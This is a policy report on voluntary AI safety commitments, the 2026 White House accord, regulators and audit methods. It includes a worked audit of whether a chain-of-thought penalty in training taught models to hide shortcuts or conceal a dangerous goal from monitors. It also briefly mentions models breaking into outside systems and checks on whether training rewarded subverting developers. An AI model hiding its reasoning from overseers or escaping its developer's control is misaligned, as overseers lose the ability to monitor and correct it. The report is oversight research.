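The scoring is inconsistent when a commitment doesn't fit a company's business. Eight of the 16 companies made no audio or image models, yet all eight received full marks for watermarking. Without those points, the overall average would fall to about 50 percent. However, a company that largely uses other developers' models can score zero for protecting model weights, even though it has few to protect.

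### Why a zero may mean silence

A zero meant that the researchers had found no published evidence, or not enough, that a company had kept its promise. It did not mean that the company had broken it. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could guard its weights heavily without saying how and score zero for security.

A company might also have a good reason for keeping quiet, since a detailed account of its defenses could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company had published something on each of the three security measures, so the others could probably disclose more than they did.

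Secrecy does not explain some of the other zeros well. Eight companies scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and outsiders must know about a reward for it to attract reports. Salesforce claimed that its existing reward program met this commitment, but it did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

High scores can be misleading too. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues found the phrase "protecting children" so vague that they gave credit for any constructive step. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. The scores therefore can't show how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior.

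They also cannot show whether the commitments lasted, because the evidence ends about three weeks before the Biden administration left office. It covers only a period when the officials who had obtained the commitments were still there to ask companies about them.

Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state a precise goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also think governments should address each commitment to the companies it suits, either by name or by their role in the supply chain. The White House did this in 2024 with a set of commitments against AI-generated sexual images, under which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different platforms. Finally, Wang and colleagues recommend that the public be able to check what companies have done. Each company could publish a report six months after signing on its actions under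 every commitment and whether it would have taken them anyway.

Anthropic already publishes a page that matches its commitments to its actions. Such a page makes a company's claims easier to find and compare, though the company still judges whether it has kept its own commitments.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Governments sought a more specific promise from companies at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed, and four more joined later. Nine of the original 16 had also signed the White House commitments, and the other seven included Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and Elon Musk's xAI.

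The easiest part of the promise for outsiders to check was that signatories would publish safety frameworks, and about a year and a half later, 12 of the 20 companies had done so. California's law now requires the largest developers to publish one.

The promise to hold back a model whose risks were intolerable was more demanding and has fared worse. Anthropic gave up its own version in February 2026.

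### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed break-ins over the summer, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the signers were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and eight other companies that had signed the 2023 commitments did not sign the accord.

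The text fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They are also meant to ensure that models do not hack into outside systems.
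2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The 2023 commitments ranged from watermarks to cancer research, while the accord is almost entirely about who checks a company's safety controls. This narrower focus is useful because outside checks were the weakest part of the earlier arrangement. However, NEPM notes that companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before.

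The clause on hacking is weaker than it seems. The companies agreed to have "robust" controls to keep their models out of other people's systems, but nobody has defined how good a control must be to count as robust. If a model breaks out again, its developer can say it had robust controls that failed.

The accord has no penalties. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism and that Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that on October 4 he announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. That deadline falls in early February 2027.

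### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signers did not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to exclude the main risks, and still meet its commitment. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack these definitions. It also has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. New California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors may fill part of this gap.

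The companies did not promise to publish the results either. The auditors report to the board committee, so customers may never learn what they found. In this respect the accord is a step back from 2023, when the companies promised public reports on significant new models. INPO also keeps its grades for nuclear plants private, but it takes serious problems to a federal regulator. The accord has no such arrangement.

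The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow down development.

It is unclear whether the accord will lead to a law or replace one. In 2023 the White House presented the commitments as the beginning of regulation. The 2026 signers wrote only that codifying the steps may make sense over time, and Trump still opposes federal legislation. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that the proposals in an earlier House report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many elements with the accord, including independent evaluation. The accord could give the bill's sponsors a text that the largest developers have already accepted.

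It could also make the bill look unnecessary. Experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the number of companies behind a promise affects public opinion more than the strength of the promise does. Zuckerberg emphasized how many companies were involved, writing that the leaders of "every major American lab" had made the commitment.

### The December and January deadlines

For two months the accord had no deadlines, so nobody could show that a company was late. It got them on December 3, 2026, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the schedule. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

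The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance, so a company could miss the date without breaking a promise. They must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor could use that month to learn how a developer works, but may have no agreed standard to judge it by until February.

Anthropic probably has the least left to do. In September it announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead a team of evaluators working inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluations for now but hopes state or pooled funds will eventually replace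 its own. It acknowledged that the industry has no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting.

An evaluator in Accenture's position can learn much more than one that tests a finished model from outside. But it also has a large financial stake in its relationship with the company it is checking, and the accord does not address this kind of conflict.

### When breaking a promise is deception

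A company that broke the accord could still face action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) warned that the companies had exposed themselves to this law by making their 2023 commitments public. The FTC had previously found that failing to keep a public promise may be unfair or deceptive.

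Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

If a developer advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls, but never gave the auditor access to them, the FTC would have a strong case because the claim would be false and customers may rely on it. If the auditor did the work but was a business partner of the developer, the case would be harder to make, because the accord doesn't define "independent". If the developer announced that it was leaving the accord, the FTC would probably have no case about its later conduct, because nobody would be misled from then on.

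Deception law therefore works best against companies that quietly neglect their promises, and does little to stop a company from withdrawing a promise in public, as Google and Anthropic have done. It also favors vague promises, because a claim to have "robust" controls is much harder to prove false than a claim to have tested a model for a stated number of hours.

A company might also argue that its promise was not material, since few people choose a chatbot based on how well its developer protects the model's weights. That argument would be weaker for the accord, whose signers wrote that developers should work in a way that builds trust with customers.

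Even when the FTC wins, it usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case over the 2023 commitments, and when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the FTC. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Lawyers expect him to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Ferguson, who also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, is the official best placed to punish a false claim about the accord.

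Lawsuits over the break-ins themselves don't depend on a promise. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident under a California computer fraud law.

### Ten developers and the UK regulator

British officials, backed by legal powers, have obtained commitments from many of the same companies. In October 2026 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that ten AI developers had changed, or committed to change, how they handle personal data: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. All except DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had signed the 2023 White House commitments.

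The ICO had started a supervision program in 2025 with 11 developers. It chose them by how likely they were to be breaking the law, how much of the British market they had and how risky their training data was. Developers often train models on text from the internet, which contains a lot of information about people who never agreed to its use. British law allows this if a company has a legitimate interest in using the data, needs it for that purpose, and does not override people's rights.

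Many developers had not justified their practices properly. According to TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), the ICO found that some companies lacked evidence that they needed the data or had not explained whether they could have used something less intrusive, such as synthetic data. It also found vague statements in privacy notices, for instance that training data "may incidentally include personal data". National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* adds that many developers did not sufficiently understand whether their datasets contained personal data.

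The developers agreed to rewrite their privacy policies, update their written justifications and provide evidence that their safeguards work. They also agreed to make it easier for people to exercise their rights over their data, such as the right to object to its use.

Existing law already covered these practices, as Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* points out, so these changes are not voluntary phase-outs. The companies were promising to comply with that law, and the regulator was giving them a chance to do so before it resorted to penalties.

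The penalties were a credible threat. In September 2026, TikTok dropped its appeals and accepted a £12.7 million fine that the ICO had imposed in 2023 over children's privacy. xAI, the eleventh developer in the program, lost its place in the talks when the ICO opened a formal investigation of its Grok system. In Washington, xAI signed the accord on the same terms as the other signatories.

The ICO also has more information than Wang and colleagues had. Developers told it about their practices, and it is monitoring their progress against what they promised, so a company that keeps quiet does not automatically score zero. It has also begun asking about the summer's break-ins, contacting several developers and their testing partners, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, to find out what risk assessments and safeguards had been in place. The accord leaves those questions to each company's own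 board.

The results are still modest. The ICO's announcement covers both changes companies have made and changes they have only promised, and all ten developers can keep training models on personal data. The ICO has described its approach as "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*. Biometric Update raises the question of what happens when a very large company ignores the law.

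The ICO also concedes that current training methods are technically hard to reconcile with data protection law, and it is discussing the law's limits with the government. If Parliament then relaxes the rules, the developers could legally drop some of their commitments.

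## How outsiders can check that a practice has stopped

It is usually harder for a company to show that it has stopped a practice than that it has started one, because outsiders who find no sign of the practice may have looked in the wrong place. When a chemical maker gives up a compound, it at least shuts a production line and its emissions fall, but an AI developer can resume a practice by changing a setting on its own computers.

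Outsiders can more easily check that a practice has stopped if it leaves evidence outside the developer. Customers can see a product feature, and a buyer has its own records of a sale. A training run, or the rule that scores a model during training, normally leaves a trace only in the developer's records. Some conduct, such as managers deciding to treat an ambiguous test result as reassuring, may leave no trace because nobody has to write it down.

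### Features and sales

The easiest way to check a feature is to use the product or inspect its code. Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers on ChatGPT, and WIRED's reporters found Meta's inactive face recognition code by examining an app on users' phones. Neither group needed the company's permission. But a test covers only the situations the testers thought of. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from such results. A company can also change a feature later, so testers have to check again.

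Outsiders can look for contracts to check whether a company has stopped selling a product. Government purchases are the easiest to trace because public bodies have to disclose many of them, which is how the FBI's project with Amazon Rekognition came to light. Buyers can also demand evidence before they sign. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that governments make audits a condition of buying from AI developers, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defense.

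A seller's logs can show who used a service and when. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looked at four large companies that sell access to AI models and found that all four identify their customers and can trace requests to an account. But the logs may not last. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and some customers can arrange for it to store less. An auditor checking a ban that began two years ago might find little evidence except bills and contracts.

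### A worked audit: was the chain of thought penalized?

Practices inside a training run are harder to check. Suppose a developer has promised not to penalize a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, because penalties can teach the model to hide its shortcuts. The developer then asks an auditor to confirm that it kept the promise for its latest model.

The auditor first has to restate the promise as a testable claim. A workable version is that no episode (one attempt at a task during reinforcement learning) got a score that depended on the text of the model's reasoning. This covers accidents as well as deliberate penalties, which matters because the known lapses were accidents.

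The auditor then needs these records:

- a list of every training run that fed into the model, and every set of tasks and grader used in each run
- the code that assembles what each grader reads
- a log of the exact text that graders received and the scores they returned
- the history of changes made while training was under way
- the company's records of how it allocated its computing power

The computing records help to show whether the list of runs is complete. If the company left a run off the list, some of its chips would have been in use at times that the listed runs don't account for.

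In a clean log, graders received the model's answers and actions but never its reasoning. A lapse would probably look like reasoning left in the text sent to a grader, rather than an instruction to punish honesty. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic found this error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, where it exposed the reasoning in about 8 percent of episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, and a separate, much smaller error had already affected one of them.

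OpenAI made a similar mistake. It built a system that detects such exposure automatically, ran it over past training and found that some graders had received the reasoning of several released models. The affected grader for GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.5 percent of episodes, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random samples of what graders received. This is more likely to catch a common fault than a rare one. The calculation below assumes that faulty episodes are spread evenly through the log.

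| Share of episodes exposed | Where it happened | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.02% | 36 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22% | 199 |
| 0.01% | Slightly more than in the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 error | 99% | About 30,000 |

Different teams build different sets of tasks, so real faults are not spread evenly. An auditor should therefore sample every set and take extra samples from the end of training. The smaller Opus 4.6 error was concentrated there, and Redwood Research thinks late episodes may have a particularly strong influence on behavior.

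A grader that was shown the reasoning may have ignored it, so exposure alone doesn't prove that the grader penalized anything. To find out, the auditor can take finished episodes, change only the reasoning and have the grader score them again. If the score changes, the reasoning affected the reward. A grader that is itself a language model may score identical text differently on two tries, so the auditor has to measure that variation first and can detect only effects larger than it.

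OpenAI's investigation had this limit. Its staff compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't, and found no effect they could easily measure. A score for how well monitors can read the model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's reviewer thought this removed about 80 percent of the concern, but described a case the evidence couldn't rule out. Suppose the model admitted to a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the episodes that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked down only those. That would be 15 of every million training episodes. In a very large training run, even so few might teach the model to stop admitting the goal, and the monitoring score would not change. The reviewer put the chance of this at perhaps 3 percent.

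A careful auditor would therefore report an upper limit on how often reasoning was exposed, rather than certify that the practice had stopped. If 30,000 randomly sampled episodes contained no exposed reasoning and the log was complete, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one episode in 10,000 was affected. This result would not show that the model's reasoning was honest, because developers also reward final answers and train new models partly on what older ones wrote, and either can change the reasoning without breaking the promise. Redwood Research thinks these indirect effects may well matter more than accidental exposure.

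The work takes little effort compared with training a model. Redwood Research estimates that someone at Anthropic could have noticed the 8 percent error in a few hours, and that one person could have spent a couple of weeks setting up a process that caught most such errors in advance.

### Proof from hardware and cryptography

The auditor in this example still relies on logs that the developer wrote. Technical attestation would reduce that reliance by producing hard-to-forge evidence of what a computer ran.

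The main proposal for checking training is to repeat part of it. Developers save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model partway through training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a verifier who picks random pairs of neighboring checkpoints and re-runs the training between them to check whether the declared code and data turn the first into the second. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running can confirm nearly every property of a run, including the model's design and its training data, if the developer gives the full record to a data center that both sides trust. Chips could also save snapshots of the weights as they work, which would make the record harder to fake. That paper estimates that this is one to five years away.

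A dishonest developer could submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with the expected values. Researchers have designed safeguards against such tricks, but one of them, randomizing the order of the training data, doesn't work when the data is generated during training, as it often is in reinforcement learning. A penalty on reasoning would occur at that stage, so these methods are weakest for the promise in the worked example and better suited to a promise not to train a model above a certain size.

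Ansari's taxonomy covers the period after training, when people use the model. It sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how ready each one is. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them, such as usage records, output filters and off-switches. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

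The mechanisms that could give a skeptical outsider proof are the least ready. One is to run the model in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip that signs a statement of what software it ran. Ansari estimates that this is two to three years away and blames the delay on companies' product decisions, since the technology already exists. Zero-knowledge proofs would go further by letting a company prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model or the question, but Ansari puts them five to ten years away.

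Most of the "ready" ratings also assume that the company running the model cooperates, but checking a company's promise matters most when the company might be breaking it.

Ansari finds that, under industry self-regulation, the lack of an independent certifier blocks attestation. An enclave's signature shows only that the chip ran software with a certain digital fingerprint. Someone still has to establish that the fingerprint belongs to the model the company named, with the safeguards it promised. If the company does this itself, outsiders have to take its word for it. Cooperating governments could set up a shared certification authority. An industry could in principle create one too, as the nuclear utilities created INPO to inspect their plants, but AI developers have not.

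### Auditing proposals and the first pilots

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends soon for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth. For now, audits can therefore catch a careless company much more reliably than a dishonest one.

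They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. This would suit promises to stop a practice, because a developer may change its training setup within weeks of passing an audit.

Until recently, outside testers mostly examined nearly finished models and had little time to do it. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, and that Britain's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in 2025. Evaluators can also refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to its *Scheming research*.

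The Hugging Face break-in led to a deeper investigation, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI had first planned two days but invited them back twice when they asked for more data. Their work was limited to seven agreed questions and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), they also could not query the main model involved.

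OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private version, so they paraphrased others. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how far to trust an edited report without seeing what was removed.

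In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will see records of how OpenAI intervened in training and will test several claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. An auditor of the chain-of-thought promise would need much the same material.

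The access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access during six weeks on site is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public might not learn of a broken promise involving one of them. But Transluce will give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

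Apollo has four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilots, because OpenAI chose to run them, but also point out that they don't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce's access was due to begin only in early December, so it is too soon to know how OpenAI will respond to an unwelcome finding.

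### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic pays Accenture, which has evaluators at Anthropic. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, but they accept free computing. The Hugging Face investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of it.

An evaluator can replace developers' fees with donations, but it still depends on developers for access. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR relies on good relations with developers, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. These concerns affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Only a law or a binding contract could guarantee access after a critical report.

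Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Brundage published the proposal alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage expects some of the demand to come from insurers and large customers, who could refuse to deal with an unaudited developer. Both would have reason to want accurate results, but mainly about risks that could cost them money, so an insurer may not care whether a developer kept a promise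 about its reasoning logs.

### The trade secret objection

Developers object that auditors could expose their trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, partly because they feared evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions and that the evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

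Companies' concern about giving outsiders access is reasonable, since Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary customer access can be used to copy some of a model's abilities. But outsiders may need a trade secret to check a safety claim. For example, OpenAI would not disclose how much reinforcement learning it had done, and Redwood Research's reviewer needed that figure to judge whether a weak penalty could have changed the model.

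Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict terms. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive files on site, under a nondisclosure agreement, and publish only their conclusion. An auditor could confirm that the safety argument still held without revealing the reinforcement learning figure. *Question mark over AI giants' audits*, in Financial Express, describes a proposal for handling disputes over publication. Companies could correct errors and flag dangerous details, but an independent reviewer would decide what to withhold, and the public report would record the redactions and any disagreement.

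Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies could sometimes offer auditors more queries and computing power instead of access to a model's internals. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, but internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input.

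The case with swapped answers is closer to the problem of checking a promise, because the auditor has to allow for doctored evidence. The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers that the researchers built, so it can't show how much access an auditor of a frontier model would need. But it suggests that a developer can't always make up for restricting access by answering more questions.

### What only employees know

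When a practice leaves no record, or the record is misleading, employees may be the only source. They know whether people follow the written rules and whether a team quietly moved a job to where auditors weren't looking.

Whistleblower law poorly protects staff who report a broken voluntary promise, because breaking one is often legal. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). Staff also need to know what their employer will do if they speak up. In August 2025, OpenAI was the only frontier developer that had published its whistleblowing policy, and it had done so after a scandal over its restrictive exit agreements,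 according to wallstreet:online's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had led the 2025 position paper on readable reasoning. Both said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes their account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Such fear would weaken any audit that depends on interviews.

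The terms of the pilots may add to the problem. Apollo's assessors can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so such an employee could not discreetly report a hidden training run to them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access and protection for auditors against retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

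California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, offers a partial remedy. If a developer wrote its chain-of-thought promise into the framework it publishes under the law, breaking the promise would be a violation that an employee could report. The law's duty to report incidents is narrower. According to Goyal and colleagues, even the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger it, because it covers only a short list of critical incidents centered on death, injury and catastrophic risk. A developer that discovered it had been penalizing its model's reasoning would almost certainly not have to tell the state.
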